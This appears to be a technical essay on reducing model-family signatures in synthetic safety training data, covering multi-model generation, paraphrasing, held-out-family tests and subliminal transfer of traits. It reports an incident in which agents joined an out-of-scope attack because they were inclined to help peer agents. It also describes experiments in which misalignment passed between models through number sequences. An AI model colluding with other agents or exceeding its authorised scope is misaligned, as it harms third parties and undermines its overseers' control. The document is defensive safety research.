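# Using several generator models, paraphrasing and human-written text to reduce model-family signatures in synthetic safety data

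## What family signatures are and what the four remedies try to do

Synthetic data is training text written by a language model. Developers use it at many stages of building a model, including safety training. To teach a model to refuse harmful requests, a developer needs thousands of example requests, each paired with a good refusal, and generating them with a language model costs far less than paying people to write them. The whole set often comes from one model or several models in the same family. A model family is a group of models that share a developer and much of their training, such as Meta's Llama models or Alibaba's Qwen models.

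Models of a family also share writing habits. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave several models the same prompts and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each answer. For five well-known chatbots, it was correct 97.1% of the time. A text's family signature is the set of regularities in wording, format and content that reveal its origin. A model trained on one family's text may therefore learn to behave safely only towards text with that signature. It might behave worse towards other text, and the developer could not see this from the training data.

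The problem matters most for agents, which are models that use tools to run commands, edit files or send email, and which increasingly work alongside other agents. A company that trains an agent does not control which models it will later work with. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents on a cybersecurity test joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, although they recognised that it was out of scope. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, attributed this partly to "a general inclination to help their 'peers'". Those agents all came from one developer, so the incident is not evidence about families, but it shows why a developer would want to train an agent to refuse another agent.

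Suppose a company runs two agents on its servers. One compiles reports. The other has administrator rights and is the target model, the model that the safety data trains. The reporting agent is running late and asks the target to shut down another team's process so that it can finish the report. By the standard that Wu and colleagues set for such pressure, the target should refuse, say what could go wrong and propose a harmless way to get the report done. In training, the target saw several thousand requests like this one, each paired with a refusal. A single Llama model, the generator, wrote all the requests. If the company later replaces the reporting agent with one that runs on a Qwen model, the target may or may not still refuse. The new agent is an unseen partner, a model that the target meets in use but whose messages were absent from its training.

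### From scenario to filter

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how synthetic data is made. A generator turns a small seed set into raw examples, and filtering and scoring then remove some of them. When the examples are meant to teach the target model about other agents, each one consists of a scenario, the other agents' messages, and the response the target should give. The generator can leave its signature on any of these parts, and the filter can strengthen it.

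The scenario sets what each party wants and which tools are available. In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) start from chains of up to five actions, such as searching the web and then managing files. They wrote a few harmful chains by hand, had a language model propose more from a stock of 42 actions, and kept 240 after review. They then built several interchangeable tools for every action. A chain of $N$ steps with $M$ tools per step yields $M^N$ versions, so three steps with three tools each make 27. All 27 use different combinations of tools but share one plot, and most of the plots came from a model. As an invented example, a Llama model that has to explain why one agent wants another's process gone might keep returning to a deadline, while a Qwen model might more often claim that a manager had approved it. *JANUS* (2026) divides scenario writing among specialised agents,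 one for the user's instruction, one for the tools and one for the grading criterion. This adds plots from other model families only if models from those families fill the roles.

The signature is easiest to see in the messages' greetings, sentence length and bullet points, and in how soon the request gets to the point. A real example similar to the invented one is the training data in *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), which teaches models to work out which of their peers to trust. In the adversarial version of that data, one Qwen model wrote the peers' reasoning on multiple-choice questions, for both right and wrong answers.

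The desired response may come from yet another model. Zhang and colleagues took their refusals from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they chose because they considered it well aligned, and had Mistral Large carry out the harmless tasks in a simulated environment.

Then a filter discards bad examples. Some of its rules are mechanical. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), which documents a small model for agents, lists rules against failed tasks, duplicates, incoherent text and moments where a simulated character steps out of the fiction. Other rules need judgement, which developers often leave to another language model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) warns that a judge related to the generator may favour the generator's style, format and wording, regardless of quality. The warning is about judges that grade finished models, but it plausibly applies to filters too. If a Llama model filters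 requests from three families, the surviving requests may be more Llama-like than the original set.

A dataset can also go wrong if the source of an example predicts its label. The target needs proper requests as well as improper ones, or it will learn to refuse everything. Suppose the developer takes the proper requests from an existing dataset that a Mistral model wrote. Every request in Llama's style should then be refused and every request in Mistral's style should be answered, so the target can score perfectly in training by recognising the style and ignoring the content of the request. This flaw is called source-label leakage. Adding more families does not fix it if each family supplies only one kind of example. The adversarial data of *Epistemic Context Learning* avoids it because the same Qwen model generates arguments for both right and wrong answers.

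### What the target reads and what it imitates

Supervised fine-tuning further trains a working model on contexts paired with desired responses. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make each token (a word or part of one) in the desired response more probable given everything before it.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, does this with fewer computing resources. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and train only a correction $BA$, the adapter, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose shared dimension is the rank $r$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter has 131,072 trainable numbers, compared with nearly 16.8 million in the full matrix. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA, used carefully, performs as well as training all the weights, as long as the dataset does not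 exceed what the adapter can store.

The loss, which is the quantity that fine-tuning drives down, usually counts only the target's own turns in a conversation. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of open training sets, defines it in a way that amounts to

$$L = -\sum_j m_j \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

where $t_j$ is the $j$th token, $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives it, and $m_j$ is 1 for a token in a desired response and 0 for any other token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reason for leaving the rest out: a model that also had to predict the prompts might memorise them instead of learning to respond.

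In the running example, the tokens of the reporting agent's request have weight zero in the loss and the tokens of the refusal have weight one. The target is therefore not trained to write requests in Llama's style, but it is trained to refuse in response to them. If all the improper requests open with the same phrase and the proper ones do not, the loss is the same whether the target learns to refuse to shut down other teams' processes or to refuse whenever it sees that phrase.

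A signature in the requests can become a cue that the target's refusals depend on, whereas a signature in the responses is something the target copies. If Claude wrote the responses, for example, the target's refusals start to sound like Claude's, and it may also take on other dispositions of Claude's. Variety in the responses does not make up for sameness in the requests, or the reverse. If Llama writes every request, the target reads only Llama's requests, even if ten families write the refusals. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) varies only the responses. Its training sets keep the same questions and change whether one model, several models or people answer them. That design can show how the source of the answers affects the target's own writing, or whether its earlier safety training survives, but not whether the target treats an unseen partner the way it treats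 a familiar one.

### The four remedies and what each assumes

The remedies make different assumptions about where the signature lies. One obvious place is wording. Sun and colleagues note that ChatGPT often begins with "certainly" and Claude with "according to the text". The signature can also lie in format, which includes headings, bold type, lists and length. It can also lie in the choice of content, meaning the scenario's plots and pretexts, which rewording doesn't change.

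Some signatures are statistical traces that no reader sees. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) cites earlier work on "subliminal learning", in which one model passed a trait to another through number sequences unrelated to the trait, when both had the same base model. Dixit's own training data consist of bare tool calls, some of which shut down another agent's process, much as in the running example. Dixit does not settle whether a disposition is passed on through the names of the tools and their arguments or through the order of the calls, but suggests testing this by replacing every name with a random synonym and training again.

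Drawing examples from several families doesn't require knowing which of these places matters. Llama's signature will differ from Qwen's, whatever each consists of, and the hope is that only the lesson stays constant across the set. The remedy assumes that the families in the mixture differ enough for an unseen family to fall within their range. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which builds data on what personal information an agent should hold back, applies the remedy thoroughly. A Qwen model, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron each run the full generation and filtering pipeline on their own scenarios, and all three act as judges once the pools merge. Each scenario still has a single author, so a target model could in principle learn three cues instead of one. *Beyond Reactivity* (2025), a benchmark rather than a training set, combines several models' writing within each sample. Mixing can also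 make a model less safe. When preference data (pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt) came from several models, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) succeeded more often.

In cross-model paraphrasing, a model other than the generator rewords each example and keeps its meaning. A Mistral model might rewrite all the Llama requests. This removes only the parts of the signature that lie in the wording, or in the format if the paraphraser also changes the layout. The looming deadline stays because it is part of the meaning. Sun and colleagues use rewriting as a probe for this reason. They have another model paraphrase, translate or summarise a text, and whatever still identifies the author must lie deeper than the choice of words. The paraphraser also has a signature. If one Mistral model rewords everything, the target learns to refuse text that looks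 like Mistral's, which is little improvement. Several paraphrasers, each rewording both proper and improper requests, would probably work better.

Style randomization varies length, format, tone or sampling settings at random, so that no single style is associated with the lesson. (Sampling settings control how random the choice of each token is.) It assumes that the signature lies in things a prompt or a setting can change. Zhang and colleagues instruct their generator to vary the complexity and language style of its requests. In the running example, the Llama model could write one request as a plain sentence, another as a memo with bullet points and a third as a curt chat message, but every memo would still be a Llama model's version of a memo. *PrivacyAlign* applies a related method to content. It generates four candidates for each profile and scenario and keeps the one whose attributes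 are rarest in the data so far. This reduces the share of the generator's most common plots, but it cannot add plots that the generator never produces.

Human-written anchors are human-written examples kept in a mostly synthetic dataset. They are used on the assumption that all families share part of the signature, since their training texts overlap and some models learn from the output of others. Text from people might dilute that shared part, which no mixture of models could do. Li and colleagues' design holds the total at 30,000 examples and replaces varying shares of one generator's output, from 30% to 90%, with either manually written text or output from many models. Anchors have a practical weakness in the running example because people seldom write to a server agent in the role of another agent, so their text may resemble neither Llama's requests nor Qwen's. If people supply only the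 proper requests, source-label leakage also returns.

### How to tell whether the bias has gone or only moved

A test of any remedy needs a held-out family, which the developer excludes from training and uses only for testing. *LLMTrace* (2025), a corpus for detecting machine-written text, describes a leave-one-family-out test, in which the developer trains on all families but one, tests on that one, then repeats with a different family left out. With requests from Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemma, a complete rotation takes four training runs. The developer has to exclude every version and size of the held-out family, because training on requests from a small Qwen model would let the target learn much of a larger one's signature.

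Removing a model family from safety data means excluding it from the paraphrasers and judges as well as the generators, since a Qwen paraphraser or judge could bring the Qwen signature back in. The boundaries between families are also unclear. Li and colleagues count two models as related when they share an architecture and much of their pretraining data, or when one learned from the other's output. In *LLMTrace*, the test model for the held-out DeepSeek family is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which, as its name indicates, is a Qwen model that learned from DeepSeek's output. If text from Qwen's own models stays in the training data, this test model is only partly unseen.

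For the running example, let the failure rate $f$ be the share of improper requests that the target goes along with. The held-out gap is then

$$\text{held-out gap} = f_{\text{held-out}} - f_{\text{seen}}$$

Both rates should come from the same scenarios, because otherwise a gap may only mean that one family wrote more persuasive pretexts. The test also needs legitimate requests, because a target that refused everyone would have a failure rate of zero with every family. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, the teammate who pushes for the unsafe shortcut follows a branching script of fixed lines, whichever model is under test. This makes the tested models comparable, but the benchmark can't measure a held-out gap unless it is changed so that each family puts the same script into its own words. Many safety experiments report a less direct measure, the attack success rate, which is the share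 of harmful test prompts that a model answers harmfully. This rate is relevant to unseen partners only if the experiment also varies who wrote the prompts.

The following figures are invented. They compare a target whose training requests all came from one family with three attempts to improve on it by mixing sources.

| Training data (invented) | Failure rate, seen families | Failure rate, unseen families | Held-out gap |
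|---|---|---|---|
| Single source | 5% | 25% | 20 points |
| Mix A | 8% | 12% | 4 points |
| Mix B | 5%, on a longer list of families | 24% | 19 points |
| Mix C | 20% | 22% | 2 points |

Mix A is a real improvement because the target fails about half as often with unseen families and does only slightly worse with seen ones. Mix B keeps the low failure rate and extends it to more families, which is useful if all of the company's agents run on models from those families. With any other family the target fails almost as often as before, so it is still biased, but toward a longer list of families. Mix C has the smallest gap, but it is the worst choice in the table for most purposes. The gap shrank because the target became four times as likely to fail with seen families. The three-point improvement with unseen families could be chance, since a failure rate of 25% on a test of 200 requests has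 a standard error of about three points.

How much a mix helps depends on the share $u$ of the target's requests that comes from unseen families. The target's overall failure rate is $(1-u)f_{\text{seen}} + u f_{\text{unseen}}$. In percent, the rate is $5 + 20u$ for the single source and $8 + 4u$ for Mix A, so Mix A is better once $u$ passes 3/16, or about 19%. Mix C, at $20 + 2u$, is better than the single source only when $u$ is above 83%, and it is never better than Mix A. These comparisons can't be made from one failure rate or from the gap between the two rates, so an experiment on any of the four remedies has to report both rates.

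## How well classifiers still name the source model after rewriting

Measuring a held-out gap takes a lot of work, so a developer can run an easier check first by applying a proposed remedy to the training text, then training a classifier to identify which model wrote it. If the classifier does no better than chance, a target model of similar ability probably has no family signature to rely on. If the classifier succeeds, the signature is still there, and the target might learn it.

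Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which model wrote a text, using 10,000 texts from each model for training and another 1,000 for testing. They did this separately for five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3), four small "instruct" models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, which have been trained to follow instructions, and the base versions of those four, which have not. The classifier was a language model that they adapted with LoRA, and it read the first 512 tokens of each text. Its accuracy was 97.1% on the chat models, where guessing would give 20%. It reached 96.3% on the instruct models and 87.3% on the base models, where guessing would give 25%.

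Models within a family are much harder to tell apart. The classifier reached 59.8% accuracy on four sizes of Qwen2.5, where chance is again 25%, and only 63.1% when separating the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions, where chance is 50%. But models from the same developer can still differ in style. The classifier separated the base and instruct versions of one Qwen model with 96.8% accuracy.

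The signature also carries over from one kind of conversation to another. A classifier trained on answers to UltraChat, a set of mostly synthetic dialogues, scored 92.4% on answers to real users' prompts. A cue that a target model learned from its safety data would therefore still be present when the model was doing other tasks.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones might be more alike. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 34 models from 11 developers wrote stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Other models then tried to name the source, with no training for the task and no list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right developer for about 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For texts from the other eight developers,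 their accuracy was only 20% and 12%, respectively.

### What each change to the text removed

Sun and colleagues altered the texts in several ways and repeated the classification each time.

| Text that the classifier read | Chat models (chance 20%) | Instruct models (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Answers written under a length limit | not tested | 93.0% |
| Answers written in plain text only | not tested | 91.4% |
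| Special characters removed | 95.1% | 93.8% |
| Special characters removed, words shuffled | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Special characters removed, letters shuffled | 39.1% | 38.6% |
| Markdown formatting only | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 57.5% |

The length instruction limited responses to a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and the plain-text instruction ruled out lists, bold type and other formatting. These crude style controls lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 3.3 and 4.9 percentage points, respectively. Most of what identifies an instruct model therefore remains when the models differ little in length or do not differ in format. This is discouraging for style randomization, although that method would vary length and format rather than hold them fixed. The researchers tested the instructions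 separately, so combining them might remove somewhat more of the signature.

Randomizing the sampling settings looks even less effective. Sun and colleagues had one Llama model answer at five temperatures between 0 and 1 (a higher temperature makes the choice of tokens more random) and trained a classifier to identify the temperature behind each answer. It was right 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This suggests that Llama's text changes little across these temperatures, so varying them probably does little to hide that Llama wrote it. Temperatures above 1 might hide it better but would make the text less coherent.

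When the researchers replaced all ordinary text with "xxx" and kept only the headers, lists, bold type and similar elements, a classifier could still identify the chat model 73.1% of the time. Yet asking the instruct models for plain text, which removes this formatting, barely lowered the classifier's accuracy, because the words alone also support a good guess, even in random order. Claude, for example, uses "the", "and", "to" and "of" less often than the other chat models do. A much simpler classifier that only weighs single words and pairs of words reached 85.5% accuracy on the chat models. When one source of evidence disappears, a new classifier can rely on another, and a target model could presumably do the same.

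Sun and colleagues had another language model, such as GPT-4o mini, paraphrase every text. The classifier's accuracy on the chat models fell from 97.8% to 91.4%, which means it made about four times as many errors (the paper gives the baseline as 97.1% elsewhere). Translating the texts into Chinese lowered accuracy no more than paraphrasing did, even though it replaced every word. The two scores differ by 0.4 points, about the standard error of a score near 91% on 5,000 test texts.

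Only summarising greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy, which was still almost three times chance. A one-paragraph summary keeps little besides the main points, so models must differ in which points they make. In the running example, even a summary of the Llama model's request would mention the looming deadline.

Cross-model paraphrasing might remove a larger share of the signature from safety data than it did in this experiment, where the prompts left the models free to decide what to include. It probably would if a developer wrote the plots and pretexts and the generator supplied only the wording. The figures above are a better guide to what to expect when the generator also invents the plots.

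### The old signature and the paraphraser's signature

Sun and colleagues obtained the 91.4% figure for paraphrased text by training a new classifier on paraphrases, each labelled with the model that wrote the original. The figure measures how much evidence of the source remains in any form. It does not show that a classifier trained on the original texts could also recognise the paraphrases, because the new classifier may rely on different cues.

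*Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026) tested how well a classifier could still name the source model after rewriting. Seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, gpt-oss-120b and three from the Qwen family, wrote passages about financial risk, which language models then rewrote in four ways. Round-trip translation took a passage into another language and back. Paraphrasing used a model from a different family than the source. Style transfer imitated the risk sections of American companies' annual reports. For evasion, the rewriting model was asked for a version whose source would be hard to detect. The table gives the accuracy of a classifier based on short sequences of characters, compared with about 14% for guessing.

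| Rewriting | Trained on originals only | Trained with the other three kinds of rewriting | Trained with all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-trip translation | 96.3% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Paraphrase | 51.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Style transfer | 49.0% | 83.4% | 99.3% |
| Evasion | 44.7% | 99.7% | 99.6% |

One type of classifier scores 51.0% or 99.8% on the same paraphrases, depending on what it was trained on. Armstrong doesn't name the rewriting models, and if passages from different sources went to different paraphrasers, the classifier could have reached 99.8% partly by recognising the paraphraser.

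Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023), in *A Ship of Theseus*, tested classifiers trained only on original texts. They ran texts by people and by six language models of the time through four paraphrasing systems, and asked whether the results still belonged to their original authors. Their best classifier had an F1 score of 0.77 on the originals (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false attributions). After one paraphrase by ChatGPT, its score fell by 57.1%, to 0.33. When the researchers instead counted ChatGPT as the correct author of everything it had paraphrased, the fall was only 6.9%, because most of the apparent errors had named ChatGPT.

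A second and third pass through ChatGPT lowered the original score only to 0.31 and 0.29. Repeating the same paraphraser is therefore a poor use of money. Dipper, a dedicated paraphrasing system, cut the score to 0.38 in one pass, but the classifier's errors spread more evenly across the candidate authors. Dipper wasn't one of those candidates, so the classifier couldn't have named it.

It may seem that Tripto and colleagues found paraphrasing to replace the signature while Sun and colleagues found it to survive. Both can be true, as a simplified classifier shows. Suppose that it gives every candidate source $k$ the score

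$$s_k = a_k(w) + b_k(c)$$

where $w$ is the wording of a text, $c$ is its content, and $a_k$ and $b_k$ measure how typical each is of source $k$. It then names the source with the highest score. For an original Llama text, both terms favour Llama. Once a Mistral model has reworded the text, $a_k$ favours Mistral and $b_k$ still favours Llama. If wording counts for more, the classifier answers "Mistral", which is the pattern in the 2023 experiment. Now train a new classifier on texts from many sources, all reworded by that one Mistral model. The wording is much the same whoever wrote the original, so $a_k$ no longer helps, and the classifier learns to depend on $b_k$. It can still tell Llama from Qwen, as in the experiment by Sun and colleagues. The paraphraser has added a signature of its own and left part of the old one in place.

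*ECHO* (2026) measures the contributions of style and content separately, although for human authors rather than source models. It describes an attack that matches anonymous peer reviews to submitted papers. When a language model heavily rewrote the reviews, the information the attacker got from style fell from 0.43 to 0.17 bits, while the information from content fell only from 1.12 to 1.09 bits. The attack became less accurate but still worked far better than chance.

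Content choices can identify a model even when the subject is fixed. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same images to describe. Gemini 1.5 Pro used an average of 5.2 basic colour words per caption, compared with 2.1 for GPT-4o, and mentioned the camera angle more often. With three possible sources, a classifier identified the source model for 99.7% of the captions, and for 92.9% when the captions were reduced to keywords. The researchers also had two Qwen2.5 models paraphrase the captions under three different prompts, and accuracy stayed between 95.6% and 97.9% in all six combinations. Both paraphrasers belong to one family and the results are reported for one paraphraser at a time, so the study only partly tests the use of several paraphrasers.

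A target model trained on paraphrased requests can learn whatever cues they contain, like the classifier trained on paraphrases. When it later receives requests from an unseen partner, it has to apply those cues to an unfamiliar style, like the classifier trained only on originals. If one Mistral model has reworded all the Llama requests, the cues may be Llama's pretexts in Mistral's wording, and a request from a Qwen agent would contain neither those pretexts nor that wording.

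Dividing the requests among several paraphrasers would help with the wording but not the pretexts. Armstrong's last column is consistent with this, because a classifier given all four kinds of rewriting together could still identify the source almost perfectly. Paraphrasers may also pass on preferences that no reader would notice in the text, and a source classifier isn't designed to detect them.

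### Signatures pass from one model to another

If the target model copies the style of the responses it is trained on, a classifier should be able to tell from its output which model wrote them. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same Qwen2.5-7B base model, one on answers from Llama and the other on answers from Gemma, and a classifier told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. When they instead fine-tuned a Llama and a Gemma base model on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. In both experiments, the fine-tuning data influenced the style more than the base model did.

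Models also inherit grammatical patterns from the models that generated their training data. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) reports that overall similarity between two models' outputs does not reliably show whether one learned from the other, and uses recurring sequences of parts of speech instead. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) also finds that models repeat their source model's sentence patterns. These patterns remained after the researchers removed format markers left over from training. However, the survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on identical data can still develop distinct signatures, because training involves randomness.

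Model families may have learned from one another, which complicates the plan of drawing examples from several of them. The three strongest models in the test by Desai and colleagues attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. One of the three, Claude Fable 5.2, had correctly attributed 93% of the texts by the earlier Kimi K2.5 to Moonshot. Anthropic has reported that both companies trained models on Claude's output without permission, which would explain the change.

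A model that can't identify a text's source might also guess a familiar developer. Desai and colleagues think this explains most of the cases where other open models' texts were credited to Claude. They make an exception for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, whose texts share specific traits with Claude's, such as dry wit. A developer who combines Claude, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 may therefore get little more stylistic variety than from one of them, even though the models come from three companies.

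A held-out family may also be too similar to a training family to provide a hard test. Sun and colleagues left one model at a time out of the classifier's training and checked which of the remaining models the classifier mistook it for. When they left out Grok, the classifier assigned 82.8% of Grok's texts to ChatGPT. Grok's requests would therefore be an easy test for a target trained on ChatGPT's. A developer could run this procedure before choosing which family to hold out. If the classifier assigns nearly all of a family's text to one training family, a small gap between the target's results on the training families and on that held-out family deserves little trust.

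### Whether the target uses what a classifier can find

None of these experiments measured refusals, and a signature that a classifier can detect does not necessarily affect how a model behaves. A source classifier is trained to name the source, but a target model is trained to give the desired response, so recognising the source helps it only if the source predicts which response is right. If the same Llama model wrote both the proper and the improper requests in the running example, and its style is the same in both, then recognising Llama does not help the target decide when to refuse. The target could still fail with a Qwen agent because its training data included none of Qwen's pretexts, but that failure would not come from relying on Llama's style.

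The signature matters a great deal when there is source-label leakage, and paraphrasing is a weak fix. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that a target could still get about 90% of labels right from the signature after one model paraphrased all the text.

Tao and colleagues found that image generators make little use of the model signature in a caption. They gave the generators captions from three models and trained another classifier to identify, from the image alone, which model had written the caption. It was right at most 49.9% of the time, where chance is 33.3%. The signature had reached the generators' internal representation of the text, since a simple classifier could identify the caption's source model 99.7% of the time from the output of one widely used text encoder. Little of that information visibly affected the images. Image generation is very different from refusing a harmful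 request, but a target model could likewise represent internally that a request sounds like Llama without this affecting its decision.

Armstrong tested whether the strength of a text's signature predicts its value as training data. In each of three rounds, a small Qwen model wrote 160 texts and trained on 80 of them. One selection rule kept the texts that a source classifier could least confidently tie to any known source. Another kept the texts that were most predictable to a fixed reference model. After each round Armstrong measured the Qwen model's perplexity on human-written text, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. Perplexity rose by 7.37 points per round under the source-based rule, by 7.54 under the predictability rule and by 7.39 when the selection was random. The difference between the two rules could easily be chance (95% interval −0.79 to +1.27). With five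 runs per rule, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more, so a smaller benefit from choosing texts with a weak signature remains possible.

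## Faithful paraphrases that passed on the paraphraser's preferences

Sun and colleagues' classifier was still 91.4% accurate on the chat models' answers after paraphrasing, so paraphrasing leaves much of the original signature in place. A paraphraser can also pass on one of its own preferences to the target model, even if every sentence keeps its meaning. This is a case of subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait by training on another model's output, even though the output is unrelated to the trait.

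### How number sequences passed on a preference for owls

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) first reported the effect, and *Nature* published the journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) saying that it loved owls, then had it continue thousands of number sequences. They filtered out every answer that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, without the system prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.

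The fresh copy named the owl in 12% of its answers to questions about its favourite animal before training, and in more than 60% after. Training on numbers from a model without the system prompt, or from models with a different favourite animal, had no such effect. A "preference" here only means how often a model gives a particular answer.

The researchers repeated the test with a trait more relevant to safety. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which is known to make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 on number sequences generated by this misaligned model, after removing 34 numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The second copy gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls. A copy trained instead on the misaligned model's worked solutions to school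 mathematics problems did so about 8% of the time, even though the researchers had kept only correct solutions without visible signs of misalignment.

Cloud and colleagues also prove that some transfer of this kind is to be expected if the generator and the target start from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument uses a squared-error loss. Let both models start at weights $\theta_0$, and let a small change $\Delta_G$ give the generator its trait. On an input $x$, this changes the generator's output by about $J_x\Delta_G$, where the matrix $J_x$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the target takes one small training step to imitate that output, its own weights change by

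$$\Delta_T = \eta\, J_x^{\top} J_x \Delta_G$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The two changes then satisfy

$$\Delta_G \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\, \lVert J_x \Delta_G \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

so the target moves in the generator's direction, or at worst at a right angle to it. Nothing in the argument requires $x$ to have any connection with the trait. It does require the same $\theta_0$. With different starting weights, the target has a different $J_x$, and the gap between the two models' outputs reflects everything else in which they differ, so the inequality no longer has to hold.

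### The same effect with faithful paraphrases

Many developers would consider paraphrasing a safety dataset. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether paraphrases can transmit the paraphraser's preferences when their meaning is fixed in advance.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as "The software update greatly improved system performance." GPT-4.1 nano then paraphrased each one 15 or 16 times, with a system prompt describing it as loving a particular animal. It was instructed to paraphrase faithfully and told that its views on the content were irrelevant. As a control, it also paraphrased the sentences without a system prompt.

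Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded those that scored 0.95 or less. They also removed paraphrases with words related to the animal, which for dolphins included "ocean", "swim" and "fin". When GPT-5-mini checked the dolphin and eagle data again, it rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases that GPT-4o-mini had accepted. Most of these had harmless faults, such as an opening "Sure!" or the phrase "pill pill organizers".

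A fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano was trained on 10,000 of these pairs, each matching a sentence and its paraphrasing instruction with the resulting paraphrase. It then answered each of 50 questions about its favourite animal 200 times. The table shows how often it named the animal in question.

| Animal | No training | Neutral paraphraser | Paraphraser with the preference | Difference in points between the two paraphrasers (95% interval) |
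|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% | +19.1 (12.3 to 25.9) |
| Eagle | 13.6% | 18.9% | 30.1% | +11.1 (5.4 to 16.9) |
| Owl | 12.9% | 13.4% | 16.9% | +3.6 (−1.1 to 8.2) |
| Elephant | 6.0% | 8.8% | 11.4% | +2.6 (1.0 to 4.3) |
| Wolf | 2.9% | 3.4% | 5.5% | +2.1 (0.3 to 4.0) |

The neutral control matters because paraphrases from a model without a system prompt already raised the eagle's share by 5.3 points and the elephant's by 2.8. In a comparison with the untrained model, those increases would have looked like effects of the hidden preference.

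Only two of the five animals show a large effect, and the result for the owl could be chance. Dogs and flies, which the researchers had tried in an earlier draft with different instructions, showed no significant effect either. The intervals reflect differences among the 50 questions, but not among repeated runs of the whole procedure. In experiments with number sequences, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the random seed used to generate the data mattered much more than the training seed. A second set of dolphin paraphrases might therefore give a result far from 19 points.

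Some trace of the preference may also have remained in the meaning. In the dolphin data, "your" appeared 21 times with the dolphin-loving paraphraser and twice with the neutral one, and "enjoy" appeared eight times compared with once. These differences could reflect a slightly warmer tone or just noise, since the researchers compared thousands of words and ran no statistical test. No human checked the fidelity of the paraphrases as a whole.

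Gisler and colleagues then made the content contradict the preference. Claude wrote 1,000 sentences hostile to dolphins, including "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures", and another 1,000 hostile to eagles. A dolphin-loving paraphraser reworded the first set, and an eagle-loving one reworded the second. The effect was about as large as before, at +18.1 points for dolphins and +12.8 for eagles. Softened wording is unlikely to explain this. Of the accepted paraphrases that the second judge rejected, only seven about dolphins and two about eagles had weakened or reversed the hostility.

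This is strong evidence against relying on a content filter, since a reader would expect those paraphrases to make the target like dolphins less, if they had any effect. It is weaker evidence that a hidden trait can survive training that opposes it. Neutral paraphrases of the hostile sentences did not make the target less fond of dolphins (34.4%, compared with 31.8% before training), so the sentences themselves put almost no pressure on the preference. A model can reword an insult without agreeing with it, but a refusal in a safety dataset trains the target to act against the request. Thousands of refusals might well outweigh any hidden inclination to go along with other agents that the target picked up from the paraphraser.

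### Which paraphrases can pass on a trait

In these experiments, the target learned to produce the paraphrases as its responses. The developer in the running example could reword the requests, the refusals, or both. The proof by Cloud and colleagues is about imitation, so it does not apply to the requests, which the target is not trained to imitate. They also put the same number sequences and code in GPT-4.1 nano's prompt, without training it on them, and its preferences did not change. Rewording only the requests is therefore probably much safer than rewording the refusals, although none of these experiments trained a model to respond to a biased model's paraphrases.

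Rewording the requests may even help. Gisler and colleagues report a finding by Schrodi and colleagues (2025) that transfer weakened when the target trained on paraphrased versions of the prompts the generator had answered. If Claude writes refusals to Llama's requests and a Mistral model then rewords the requests, the target would learn Claude's refusals in a slightly different context from the one in which Claude wrote them. If the finding extends to this case, rewording would reduce the transfer of any hidden trait in the refusals, apart from any effect on Llama's signature.

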